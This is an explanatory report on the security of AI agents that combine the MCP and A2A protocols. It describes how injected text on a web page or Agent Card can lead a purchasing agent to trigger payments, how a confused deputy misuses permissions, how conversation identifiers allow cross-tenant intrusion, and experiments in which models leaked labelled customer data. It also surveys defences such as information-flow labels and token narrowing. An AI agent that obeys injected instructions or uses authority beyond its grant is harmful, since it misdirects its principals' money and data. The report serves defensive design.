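# Security risks when AI agents pass content, delegated authority and tool access across protocols

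## Agents, protocols and the points where they connect

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool can be almost anything another program offers, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. Many agents need tools from several suppliers, and some hand part of a job to an agent that a different team or company runs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that defines how an application finds and calls tools and data sources. Another open standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), defines how one agent finds another and gives it tasks.

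Both protocols have security rules, but a system that uses both must also handle text that arrives over one connection and leaves over another, and permissions that were given for one job but end up being used for a different one. Composition means joining two or more protocols or servers in one system. A composed system can fail even when every part follows its own specification, because no single specification covers how the parts connect.

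Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 so that developers would not have to build a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application with an outside tool. Ten applications and fifty tools would need 500 connectors without a shared standard, but only 60 implementations if each application and tool implements the protocol once. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes this as a move from N × M to N + M. Google introduced A2A in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. On 17 August, A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also houses MCP.

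Several other protocols have confusingly similar names. Agent Network Protocol is a stack of standards that agents use to identify and find one another across the open internet. Agent Communication Protocol, IBM's standard for messages between agents, merged into A2A in August 2025. Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to code editors. The last two share the abbreviation ACP, and *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists a third protocol that uses it, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe.

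### A purchasing assistant

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer runs a purchasing assistant that reads a supplier's web page through one tool server and the manufacturer's invoices through another. When a bill falls due, the assistant uses A2A to pass the payment task to an accounts agent, which has a payment tool. The manufacturer is the principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for. Passing on the payment task is delegation, which means giving another party permission to act for the principal.

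The host is the application that runs the assistant's language model. It holds the model's context (all the text available to the model at a given moment) and connects the model to tool servers, which are programs that offer tools or data over MCP. For each server, the host creates a client, a small component that communicates only with that server. The accounts agent is a remote agent with its own model, context and tool servers. The assistant communicates with it only through A2A.

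| Connection | Protocol | What comes back | What the far side can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to web-reading server | MCP | Text that an outsider wrote | Fetch pages |
| Assistant to invoice server | MCP | The manufacturer's invoices | Read invoices |
| Assistant to accounts agent | A2A | Progress reports and a confirmation | Take on payment tasks |
| Accounts agent to payment server | MCP | A receipt | Move money |

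The assistant takes no part in the connection in the bottom row and cannot see it.

### One tool call over MCP

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to settle this month's bill from one supplier. The client for the invoice server first requests a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in plain language and a schema for the arguments. The host adds these to the model's context alongside the employee's request. The model then produces structured text that names a tool, say one that looks up invoices, and fills in the supplier's name. This text has no effect outside the host unless the host decides to carry out the call, perhaps after asking the employee.

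If the host goes ahead, the client sends a web request. The headers give the protocol version, the method and the name of the tool. The body holds the arguments and a metadata field that identifies the client software and the features it supports. The server looks up the invoice and returns a result marked as complete. If the server needs more input, such as a confirmation, it instead returns a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. Finally, the host adds the result to the model's context, and the model chooses its next action based on everything in that context.

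That final step falls largely outside the standard. The introductory documentation of the Model Context Protocol limits the protocol to exchanging context and leaves each application to decide how to use the model and manage the context it receives. The standard does cover isolation, however. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces these boundaries.

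In the example, the same model reads the outputs of the web-reading server and the invoice server in one context, even though the two servers never exchange data. The host here is a bridge, the general name for a host, relay or coordinating agent that carries content or permissions from one connection to another. The assistant is also a bridge, between MCP and A2A, when it writes to the accounts agent.

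### The revision of 28 July 2026

The request above follows the MCP revision dated 28 July 2026. Under the previous version, from November 2025, client and server opened with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that the client had to attach to all later requests. In practice this tied a client to one running copy of a server, which made large services awkward to run. The new version drops the handshake and the session. Every request now includes the information needed to process it, so any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

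Servers often still need to remember things between calls. A server that keeps a shopping basket, for instance, now returns an identifier for it (a "handle"), which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call. The announcement describes this as an improvement because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. It also means that identifiers once kept outside the model's context now pass through it, next to text from every other server. The Agentic AI Foundation warns developers that a handle with unlimited power only moves the risk from one layer to another, and advises them to limit what each handle can do, check it on every use and let it expire.

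The tool's name now travels in a header, so a gateway (a checkpoint through which a company routes its traffic) can allow or block a call without opening the body. A company could, for example, stop the purchasing assistant from ever calling a payment tool directly. But the header only shows which tool the model picked, not what in the context led the model to pick it.

The revision also marks the sampling feature for removal, with at least twelve months' notice. Sampling lets a tool server request generated text from the host's model, reversing the usual direction of requests. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide based on the release candidate, says the feature is being removed for security reasons, because this reversal complicated trust boundaries and made servers harder to reason about. Servers that need generated text are now expected to call a model provider directly.

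### Tokens and scopes

The invoice server should release the manufacturer's records only to authorized programs. For remote servers, MCP relies on OAuth, the web standard that lets a user give one application access to an account in another. The program presents an access token, a string that stands for a limited permission, instead of the user's password. The token's scope is the set of actions and resources that the permission covers, such as reading invoices but not changing them.

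The client requests a token, an authorization server issues it once the user has agreed, and the tool server accepts or refuses it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the tool server must not only validate the token but also check its audience (the server it was issued for), enforce its scopes and apply any local policy. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes MCP tokens as short-lived and valid for a single tool server, but adds that many implementations omit the audience check, which the standard requires. Authorization itself remains optional in MCP, and Jaiswal recalls that many early servers ran on users' own machines without it.

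The July revision tightened this part of the standard in several places, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) sets out:

- An authorization server should now state its identity when it answers a client, and the client must compare that identity, where present, with the one on record before going any further. This closes a hole in which a client could mix up two authorization servers.
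- A client must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.
- The older method of registering client software, in which a client signs up afresh with each authorization server, is on its way out. In the newer method the client publishes a document about itself, and authorization servers look it up.

The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its job needs. A tool server should tell clients which scopes a resource requires, so that they don't request more. But an agent may find partway through a long job that it needs another permission. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that, under the revised text, clients keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for new ones. A task can therefore finish with wider permissions than it had at the start.

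All of these rules concern one client, one server and the token between them. A correct token lets the assistant read invoices but doesn't restrict what the assistant does with them afterwards.

### One task over A2A

Once the assistant has the invoice, it first fetches the accounts agent's Agent Card, the document that lists an A2A agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The card is at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, so a client that knows the domain can find it. Since version 1.0, the card has listed several addresses in order of preference, each with the transport it supports, and the client picks the first one it can use.

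Everything on the card is the agent's description of itself. The publisher can sign the card cryptographically, but A2A does not require this. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it. The client must separately decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key, as Ghumare (2026) stresses in the second part of his guide.

Next, the assistant logs in using the method specified in the card and sends a message. A message consists of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. The accounts agent can reply immediately with a message. For longer work, it opens a task, which is a record with an identifier, a history and a state.

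Version 1.0 defines nine task states. An active task is "submitted" and then "working". It can pause in "input required" or "auth required", and it ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". The ninth state, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder. The assistant can follow progress by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open, or registering a web address where the accounts agent sends updates. Any message sent to a task after it has ended produces an error. The accounts agent returns the task's output, here a payment confirmation, as an artifact.

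The protocol provides the "auth required" state for work that needs a credential or a person's approval partway through. The accounts agent might use it for any payment above a certain sum. If the assistant cannot give the approval itself, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request up to whoever gave it the job. Ghumare points out that, under the specification, entering the state authorises nothing by itself, and an agent must not assume that a credential it obtained during one pause also covers later messages on the same task. Separate commerce protocols that run alongside A2A handle the authorisation of the payment itself.

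The assistant never sees how the accounts agent works, because A2A treats remote agents as opaque. The caller gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets competing companies cooperate without exposing their internals. Lotfi and colleagues regard this opacity as the main difference in trust between A2A and MCP. An MCP server is under the host's control, while an A2A agent is an independent peer whose client cannot check what it does with the data and credentials it receives.

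They also describe login in A2A as strictly hop by hop. The accounts agent can verify that the purchasing assistant is calling, and the payment server can verify that the accounts agent is calling, but neither login identifies the employee who made the original request.

### How widely the protocols are used

MCP has spread quickly. In its July announcement, the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits, and more than a billion total downloads each for the TypeScript and Python versions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reports over 400 million downloads a month, four times the level at the start of the year, and more than 950 tool servers in the directory for its Claude products. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the growth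 is still hard to dismiss.

A2A's use is harder to measure. Ghumare cites support from more than 150 organisations, up from about 50 partners at its launch, but an organisation can support a standard without using it much. It isn't clear how many A2A tasks cross company boundaries on a typical day.

On 24 November 2026, Google made MCP servers generally available for eight Workspace products: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Chat and Tasks. According to a Google Workspace notice to developers, from 1 February 2027 external AI agents must access Workspace data through these servers or through Google's command-line tool, which itself calls them. Agents that a customer runs internally are exempt and may keep using the older programming interfaces. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026), which announced the change, reports that Workspace reaches 4 billion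 users and 13 million organisations.

The rule gives Google a single place to monitor and limit what outside agents fetch. It does not govern how an agent interprets an email it has read, and the terms that take effect the same day include a disclaimer about harm from third-party agents.

### What encryption and login leave open

Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, is one of two kinds of failure that recur when agents connect to outside systems. A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one stretch of text. The host can label each piece, and the labels influence the model, but they don't restrict it the way file permissions restrict a program. An agent that was only supposed to read a web page can therefore end up following instructions written on it.

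The other failure, the confused deputy, is much older than language models. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 article about a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics on its use. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had permission to write to that file and the user did not, but the operating system had no way to determine whose authority the compiler was using.

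Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem often occur together, but either can happen alone. Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy without any prompt injection. A hidden sentence that only makes an assistant write a slanted summary is prompt injection, but it doesn't misuse anyone's permissions. For an agent with valuable tools, the dangerous case is the combination, in which the agent uses its authority to carry out an outsider's instructions.

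Standard security measures do little to prevent this combination. Encryption stops third parties from reading or changing a message in transit, login shows which party sent it, and a token's scope defines what kinds of action that party may request. Suppose the supplier's page contains a sentence aimed at purchasing software, perhaps put there by the supplier or left by a stranger in a customer review. Every check still passes, because the page came unaltered from the supplier's site, the assistant is the manufacturer's, and the accounts agent has permission to pay bills. Whether the sentence should trigger a payment depends on what it means and who wrote it, and certificates and tokens don't establish either.

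The same is true of a signed Agent Card. Its descriptions and sample requests can enter the client's model like any other text, so Ghumare advises developers to treat the card as untrusted input. Something else in the system has to judge whether a message may trigger an action. Which part should do that, and whether it should involve a person, is disputed.

### Content, permission and tool access

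Three things cross from one connection to the next when the purchasing assistant pays a bill.

The first is content. The assistant's model reads the supplier's page and the invoice and uses them to write a message with a payee, an amount and an account number. Some of those words may come straight from the page, but they reach the accounts agent in a message from a colleague's software, over a connection with a valid login. Their provenance, the record of where they came from and who handled them, is lost unless somebody built the system to keep it. The manufacturer could attach this record to the message as structured data, but that would help only if the accounts agent were set up to check for it.

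The assistant keeps its token for the invoice server, as it should, because the token is meant only for that server. It logs in to the accounts agent and sends a request in natural language. The accounts agent then pays with its own credential, which existed before the employee's request and may cover far larger sums than this bill. The employee allowed one payment to one supplier, but that limit reaches the accounts agent only to the extent that the message describes it.

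The assistant has access to two tool servers, both read-only, but it can still cause a payment by sending a task to the accounts agent. Its reach therefore includes whatever that agent will do on request. An auditor cannot work out this reach from the assistant's side, because A2A hides a remote agent's tools. The Agent Card lists the skills that the accounts agent advertises, but it doesn't have to list the tools behind them.

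## How content from outside becomes an instruction

Text from the supplier's web page loses its provenance in stages on its way to the accounts agent.

### From the web page to the payment

Suppose the page includes a sentence about where to send payments. The table follows that sentence to the accounts agent's payment tool.

| Step | Information about origin that remains | Information that can disappear |
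|---|---|---|
| Server turns the page into a tool result | The page's address | Which passages the supplier wrote and which came from a customer review |
| Host adds the result to the context | The host's record of which tool call returned the text | A firm boundary, for the model, between the page and the employee's request |
| Model writes a message | The host's list of everything in the context | Which input each word came from |
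| Assistant sends the message over A2A | The assistant's login and the message's identifiers | The list of inputs, unless developers attach it |
| Accounts agent calls the payment tool | The fact that the assistant sent the request | Any sign that a web page was involved |

The loss in the third row is the hardest to repair. Other software can follow values as an ordinary program copies them from place to place, but a language model draws on its whole context for every word it produces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem. For now, careful designers have to assume that every input influenced the output.

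The loss in the fourth row comes from the protocol's design. The message format in Google Cloud's documentation has fields for identifiers, the sender's role, the content, metadata and extensions, but none dedicated to the content's origin. Developers could put the origin in the metadata. Microsoft (2026) describes a system that uses metadata to record the type and version of each part of a message, and the user or session for the whole message.

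According to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker (an agent that coordinates others) in a chain generates its own conversation and task identifiers for the requests it receives. These identifiers cover only one hop, so the last agent in the chain cannot use them to identify the first.

Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, tested what happens to a label when a model passes data from MCP to A2A. A host read a customer record over MCP, and its model then decided whether to send a message to a remote A2A agent. Each record had three versions, one that began with a header marking it as confidential, one that began with a header marking it as public and fine to share, and one with no header. All three contained the same six values of interest, including a name, an account identifier and an internal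 note. Four models each handled ten records four times in each version, for a total of 480 trials.

With the public header, Claude Sonnet 5 sent at least one of the values in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 5 of 40 without a header and 1 of 40 with the confidential header. Three GPT-5.6 models sent values in 10, 5 and 0 of 40 trials with the public header, and in none with the other two versions. But the header appeared in the outgoing message at most once in any set of 40 trials, so the remote agent received customer data with almost no indication of how it could use that data.

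Nearly all of these disclosures happened with the public header, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model that leaked confidential values would also pass on the warning. It shows that models respond very differently to a label written into the text. Such a label is no more reliable than the text around it, since anyone who can edit the record can edit its header.

### Other ways in

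Web pages are one kind of tool result, along with emails, documents and database records. Outside text also reaches a model through four other carriers:

- Tool descriptions come from the developer or operator of the tool server.
- Agent Cards can enter the context when a client is choosing which remote agent should get a task.
- Artifacts contain text from an agent whose own sources the caller cannot see.
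- Shared conversation state is the history that a remote agent keeps from one task to the next. It can bring old text into a new job.

In *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, a survey of threats and defences, Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) point out that a malicious page can affect an agent that never opens it, if that agent uses another agent's summary of the page, data extracted from it or a subtask based on it.

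False information can spread in the same way without a hidden instruction. Lotfi and colleagues note that A2A offers no way to verify the skills listed on an Agent Card, even a signed one. An agent could advertise a skill it lacks, receive confidential data for a task and return an invented result. The next agent would then work from that result, and the protocol would raise no error. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a trusted third party sign a statement about each skill, which clients would check before delegating sensitive work. That would make somebody accountable for the claim, but it wouldn't guarantee the quality of each result.

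### Trust in the sender

It is reasonable for the accounts agent to accept messages from the purchasing assistant, because both work for the manufacturer, the assistant has logged in, and paying bills is the accounts agent's job. The message also arrives as a request from a client, which is how the accounts agent normally receives instructions. The sentence about payments, which was only material for the assistant to read on the web page, may therefore become part of the accounts agent's task.

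A valid login doesn't show that the content can be trusted, so *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes that the receiver label the content with its verified source, keep the label when the content enters memory or contributes to a new result, and check it before any protected operation. In the purchasing example, the verified source would be the assistant, so the label would help only if it traced the content back to the web page.

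Deng and colleagues recommend message formats that label each part as instruction or content, with software at the boundary between agents enforcing the distinction. This would help if the assistant quoted the supplier's page in a separate content field, but less so if the assistant's model had already followed the instructions on the page and written the payment order in its own words.

### Trust labels

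A more dependable method keeps labels outside the text, where ordinary software reads them and the model cannot change them. This is a form of information-flow control, which tracks data through a system and restricts where it can go. Two ideas from the 1970s underlie it. Dorothy Denning described ordered classes of data, with rules for which class may flow into which. Kenneth Biba's integrity rule prevents less trustworthy data from influencing actions that require more trustworthy inputs. *SPA* (2026), a proposed design for agents that keep information between requests, builds on both ideas.

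For an agent, the central rule is that an output is no more trusted than its least trusted input:

L(out) = min L(in)

L is the trust level, and the minimum covers everything that could have influenced the output. Many papers rank untrusted data higher and so take a maximum (a "join") instead, which gives the same result.

Trusted content has level 1 and untrusted content has level 0. The employee's request has level 1, and so does the invoice if the manufacturer's staff have checked it. The supplier's page has level 0 because outsiders can write on it. The assistant's model has all three in its context when it writes to the accounts agent, so the message gets the lowest of their levels, min(1, 1, 0) = 0.

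If the label is sent with the message over A2A, the accounts agent combines it with the level of its own instructions, which is 1. The payment call gets the lower of the two levels, min(1, 0) = 0. The manufacturer's policy requires level 1 for payments, so the software blocks the call or asks a person.

If the message arrives without its label, the accounts agent has to choose a level itself. It recognises the assistant's login and wrongly assigns 1. The payment call then has level min(1, 1) = 1, so the accounts agent, applying the rule correctly, makes the payment.

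Even when a label reaches the receiver, it is only the sender's claim, and a compromised assistant could label everything 1. The receiver can guard against this by using the lower of the stated label and its own trust level for the sender. A known colleague's software could then lower a message's level but never raise it above the level the receiver grants that colleague.

The same method protects secrets when the label lists who may read the text. If a text draws on two documents, only people on both lists may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an assistant that answers email for a user called Alex. One email, from Priya, contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. A reply based on both emails has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant cannot send it to Marco without approval.

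Trust labels are imprecise because the software cannot determine which inputs the model used. In the purchasing example, the policy stops the payment even if the page is harmless and had no effect on the message.

### Conversations without an owner

Labels on individual messages don't cover text that a remote agent already holds. An A2A agent can group several tasks into one conversation under an identifier called contextId. The stored history may include a client's preferences, earlier approvals and business data.

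In a formal analysis of the specification, Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A version 1.0 does not assign an owner to the contextId, which identifies a conversation. A task belongs to the authenticated client that created it, and the server must check authorisation for operations on that task. The specification does not require such a check for conversations, and it explicitly allows a client to start a new task in an existing conversation by supplying only the contextId.

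Suppose the accounts agent serves several companies. A client from another company can add a task to the manufacturer's conversation if it has a valid login and the manufacturer's contextId, and the server breaks no rule by accepting the task. The reply may draw on the manufacturer's history and reveal approvals or payment data. The outsider's message also becomes part of that history, so it can distort the manufacturer's later tasks.

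The outsider needs the contextId, and a long random one is hard to guess. But a contextId exists to group tasks, and nothing requires the parties to protect it like a password. An early version of the protocol from Google described the context as an optional identifier that the server generates. Version 1.0 also lets servers accept values that clients supply.

Some developers already rely on the identifier for more than grouping. One team, in an account on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, describes putting the application, user and session into it because A2A has no dedicated place to state who is asking. The remote agent extracts the user from the identifier and uses that user's token to read a data catalogue. The team says this works because it controls both the client and the remote agent. It notes that under version 1.0, clients are discouraged from supplying their own identifiers unless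 they understand how the server will process them.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a simple ownership check in which the server records which authenticated client created each contextId. If anyone else sends a message with that contextId, the server must reject it with an authorisation error, without accessing the stored history, unless the owner has agreed to share the conversation. The A2A project's steering committee has responded to the report and is working with the researchers on the specification. In the meantime, server developers can add the check themselves.

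The check keeps strangers out of the history, but it does nothing about text that the rightful owner brings in. If the assistant passes on a sentence from the supplier's page, that sentence becomes part of the manufacturer's own conversation. The remote agent would have to store the sentence's trust label with it.

### Separating planning from untrusted text

If the assistant keeps everything in one context, a single web page lowers the trust level of everything its model writes afterwards. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern to avoid this. One model plans the work and has access to tools but never receives untrusted text, which is read by a second, quarantined model that has no tools.

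CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this idea. Its planning model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a separate layer that applies policies to each tool call, based on where the data came from and how the program uses it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that without policies, CaMeL performs no data-flow checks. The supplier's page still could not change the plan, but a false account number could pass through it unchecked.

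*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible system called FIDES. It keeps a label for the planning model's context. When a tool result would lower that label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have the quarantined model extract information from it. The planning model can also read the variable's contents directly, but its context then becomes untrusted.

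FIDES labels the decision to call a tool separately from each argument of the call, so the manufacturer could require a trusted payee and account number but allow untrusted text in the payment's reference line. The quarantined model can still make mistakes or follow instructions in what it reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. The email can corrupt the content of the next tool call, though it cannot determine which call is made.

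Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text contains. For these, FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. The planning model could use it to check whether the supplier's page announces a price change, for example. A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction, so a policy may allow it to influence an action. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

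Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted data without enforcing policies reduced this to 21, and enforcing policies as well reduced it to zero. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes with policies on, but the researchers inspected these and found that they weren't real policy violations.

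Security came at a large cost in completed tasks, even when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures were by design. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. The same policy would block a purchasing assistant from making payments based on an unchecked document. Other failures happened because the model had trouble with variables, and a stronger model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

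### Counting approvals as well as failures

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion by up to 30% in earlier tests. They argue that the comparison was unfair because the protected agents had to work without human help, while the ordinary agents could take any action, including ones that real products would ask a person to approve. They therefore counted the tasks each agent completed without human approval, with the ordinary agent needing approval for every consequential action. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1% and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%.

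PRUDENTIA gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, so that the model can avoid actions that need approval. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8), though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). These counts assume that people make the correct decision each time they are asked for approval.

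That assumption is doubtful. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users of the company's coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests pile up. FLOWSH applies labels to the command line. A short command can start many programs, and nobody can reliably predict its effects, so FLOWSH observes which files and network addresses the command uses and holds back changes to files until it has checked them. It also stores labels with the files, so a later session inherits them.

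Kim and colleagues ran 19 prompt-injection tests on FLOWSH without human approvals. No attack succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. In tests with approvals, they compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that also required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. On 17 office tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than the sandbox, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

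Other designs from 2026 try to contain untrusted text while still letting agents use it. *APPA* lets an agent read the text in a temporary copy of its context, which returns only an answer in a fixed format and leaves the original context unchanged. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a model use tools after reading untrusted data, but restricts its tool calls from then on. *SafeFlow* keeps labels attached to messages between agents and to data they retrieve from storage. A model cannot remove a label by explaining why the text is safe, and a blocked action can be released only by an explicit rule.

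### What the labels miss

All of these guarantees depend on correct labels and on the components the designers chose to trust. CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA assume that the tools are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious tool descriptions from their claims. Like a malicious tool description, a malicious Agent Card would get past the labels if it entered the context as a trusted description.

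FIDES also tracks only the direct movement of data. An observer who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn something from it, even if the assistant sends out no secret text. A message to the accounts agent, for example, could reveal that a bill is due. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions.

A label can also get lost within a single system. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) examines HCP, an experimental system for running agents. HCP checks labels when data move through special references. Once an agent has permission to read the full text, however, the text becomes an ordinary string without a label, and the agent can put it into a later call that passes the destination check. A stricter setting that returns only a reference prevented this in the tests, as long as the agent had no other way to get the text.

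An A2A message usually consists of such ordinary strings, so the accounts agent has no label to check when it receives one. The sender can still enforce its own policy before the message leaves. The manufacturer could treat any request to the accounts agent as a consequential action and stop the assistant from sending one after it has read an untrusted page. This requires no change to A2A, but it also blocks harmless requests or sends them to a person for approval.

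Microsoft has built a prototype that carries labels over MCP. The host and the tool server put the labels in the metadata of tool calls and results, and software that doesn't recognise the labels can ignore them. GitHub's tool server can label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as private and trusted. An experimental option in GitHub's command-line agent reads these labels and applies policies, but only to some of that server's tools. The labels are not yet part of the MCP standard, though Microsoft plans to propose them.

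A label is not enough if an agent along the way can change it. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) compared unsigned labels with labels that carry a cryptographic code. Only the software layer that handles the tool calls has the key, so an agent that alters a label cannot produce a valid code for it. Both kinds stopped the attacks within a single trusted system, but the unsigned labels failed when they passed through a compromised agent. The layer also keeps its own record of which data influenced each call, because a compromised agent could otherwise present a valid label that belongs to something else.

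This protection covers only calls that pass through that layer. If an outside firm runs the accounts agent, the firm and the manufacturer would need a shared layer or some way to verify each other's labels. They would also have to agree on what "trusted" means, because a supplier that one company has vetted may be unknown to the other.

FLOWSH gives each network address a single label, so everything returned from GitHub gets the same trust level regardless of who wrote it. Likewise, an accounts agent's own records and text it had copied from the web would get the same label if the agent sent both from one address. FLOWSH also checks network requests before they leave, because it cannot recall data that another server has already received.

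## How permissions change when a task is handed on

Suppose the supplier's bill comes to $4,800. The employee who requests the payment can approve up to $10,000 at a time, and the accounts agent's own account with the payment server allows up to $50,000. Which limit applies depends on how the permission gets from the employee to the payment server.

The payment server needs a record of which program is calling, for whom, and with what scope. The manufacturer is the principal, but a token would normally name the employee who gave the permission on its behalf. Many systems record only part of what the server needs. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposed addition to OAuth, attributes this to existing standards, which provide no consistent way to describe one party acting for another. It would give tokens separate fields for the registered client software, the principal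 who authorised the action and the party carrying it out.

### Three ways to pass on a permission

The assistant could forward the employee's own payment token to the accounts agent. The payment server would then treat the accounts agent as the employee and accept payments of up to $10,000 to any supplier. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation, which it defines as having another party's rights in some context while being indistinguishable from that party. An audience check wouldn't prevent this, because the token is meant for the payment server. Any agent that handled the token could also reuse it.

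Alternatively, the accounts agent could use its own account. The payment server's records would then show the right program but not the employee, and the limit would be $50,000. Many organisations let several agents share one key, so the records don't show which program acted either. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

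The remaining method is to exchange the token for a narrower one at each step. In the purchasing example, this takes two rounds:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server the employee's token and a token that identifies the assistant. It receives a new token that is valid only for the accounts agent, and presents it when it sends the task.
2. The accounts agent sends the authorization server the token it has just received and one that identifies the accounts agent. It receives a token that is valid only for the payment server.

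The final token names the employee as its subject and the accounts agent as the current actor. It can also list the assistant as an earlier actor.

| Method | Caller on record | Person on record | Largest payment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding the employee's token | The employee | The employee | $10,000 |
| Using the accounts agent's own account | The accounts agent | Nobody | $50,000 |
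| Exchanging the token for one limited to this bill | The accounts agent | The employee | $4,800 |

The bottom row depends on choices that the standard leaves open. Jones and colleagues allow the new token to be narrower than the old one but don't require it. If the accounts agent leaves out its own identity token, the new token names only the employee, which is impersonation again. The authorization server should also check which program is requesting the exchange, because otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

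A token that covers several services can also grant more access than intended, because every requested right applies at every service named in the request. Suppose the accounts agent needs to read from the invoice server and write to the payment server. If it requests both rights for both servers in a single token, it gets all four combinations, including permission to change invoices. Requesting a separate token for each server would avoid this.

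### The narrowing rule

A permission should never grow as it passes from one party to the next. If G(i) is the set of actions permitted at step i, then

G(i+1) ⊆ G(i)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Otsuka and colleagues call this principle scope attenuation. For the supplier's bill, the grants could be:

- G(0), the employee's authority: payments of up to $10,000 to any approved supplier.
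- G(1), the permission given to the assistant: one payment of up to $4,800 to this supplier.
- G(2), the permission given to the accounts agent: one payment of exactly $4,800 to this supplier within the next five minutes.

Each grant lies within the previous one. But if the assistant forwards the employee's token, G(2) becomes payments of up to $10,000 to any approved supplier. This may look harmless in an audit because it is still within the employee's authority, but it exceeds what the employee gave the assistant. Using the accounts agent's own account breaks the rule more clearly, because its $50,000 limit is higher than even the employee's.

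The agent's role also sets a limit. If A is everything the accounts agent may do for anyone, and G is the permission for this task, then the agent should hold only

H = A ∩ G

where ∩ means the actions that both sets contain. The accounts agent may pay up to $50,000 in general and $4,800 for this task, so its limit is the smaller figure, $4,800. A service that uses only the agent's account applies A and ignores G. A service that receives a forwarded token applies the employee's permissions and ignores A. To apply both limits, the service must be able to identify both parties. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, therefore require credentials to keep the agent's identity separate from that of the principal.

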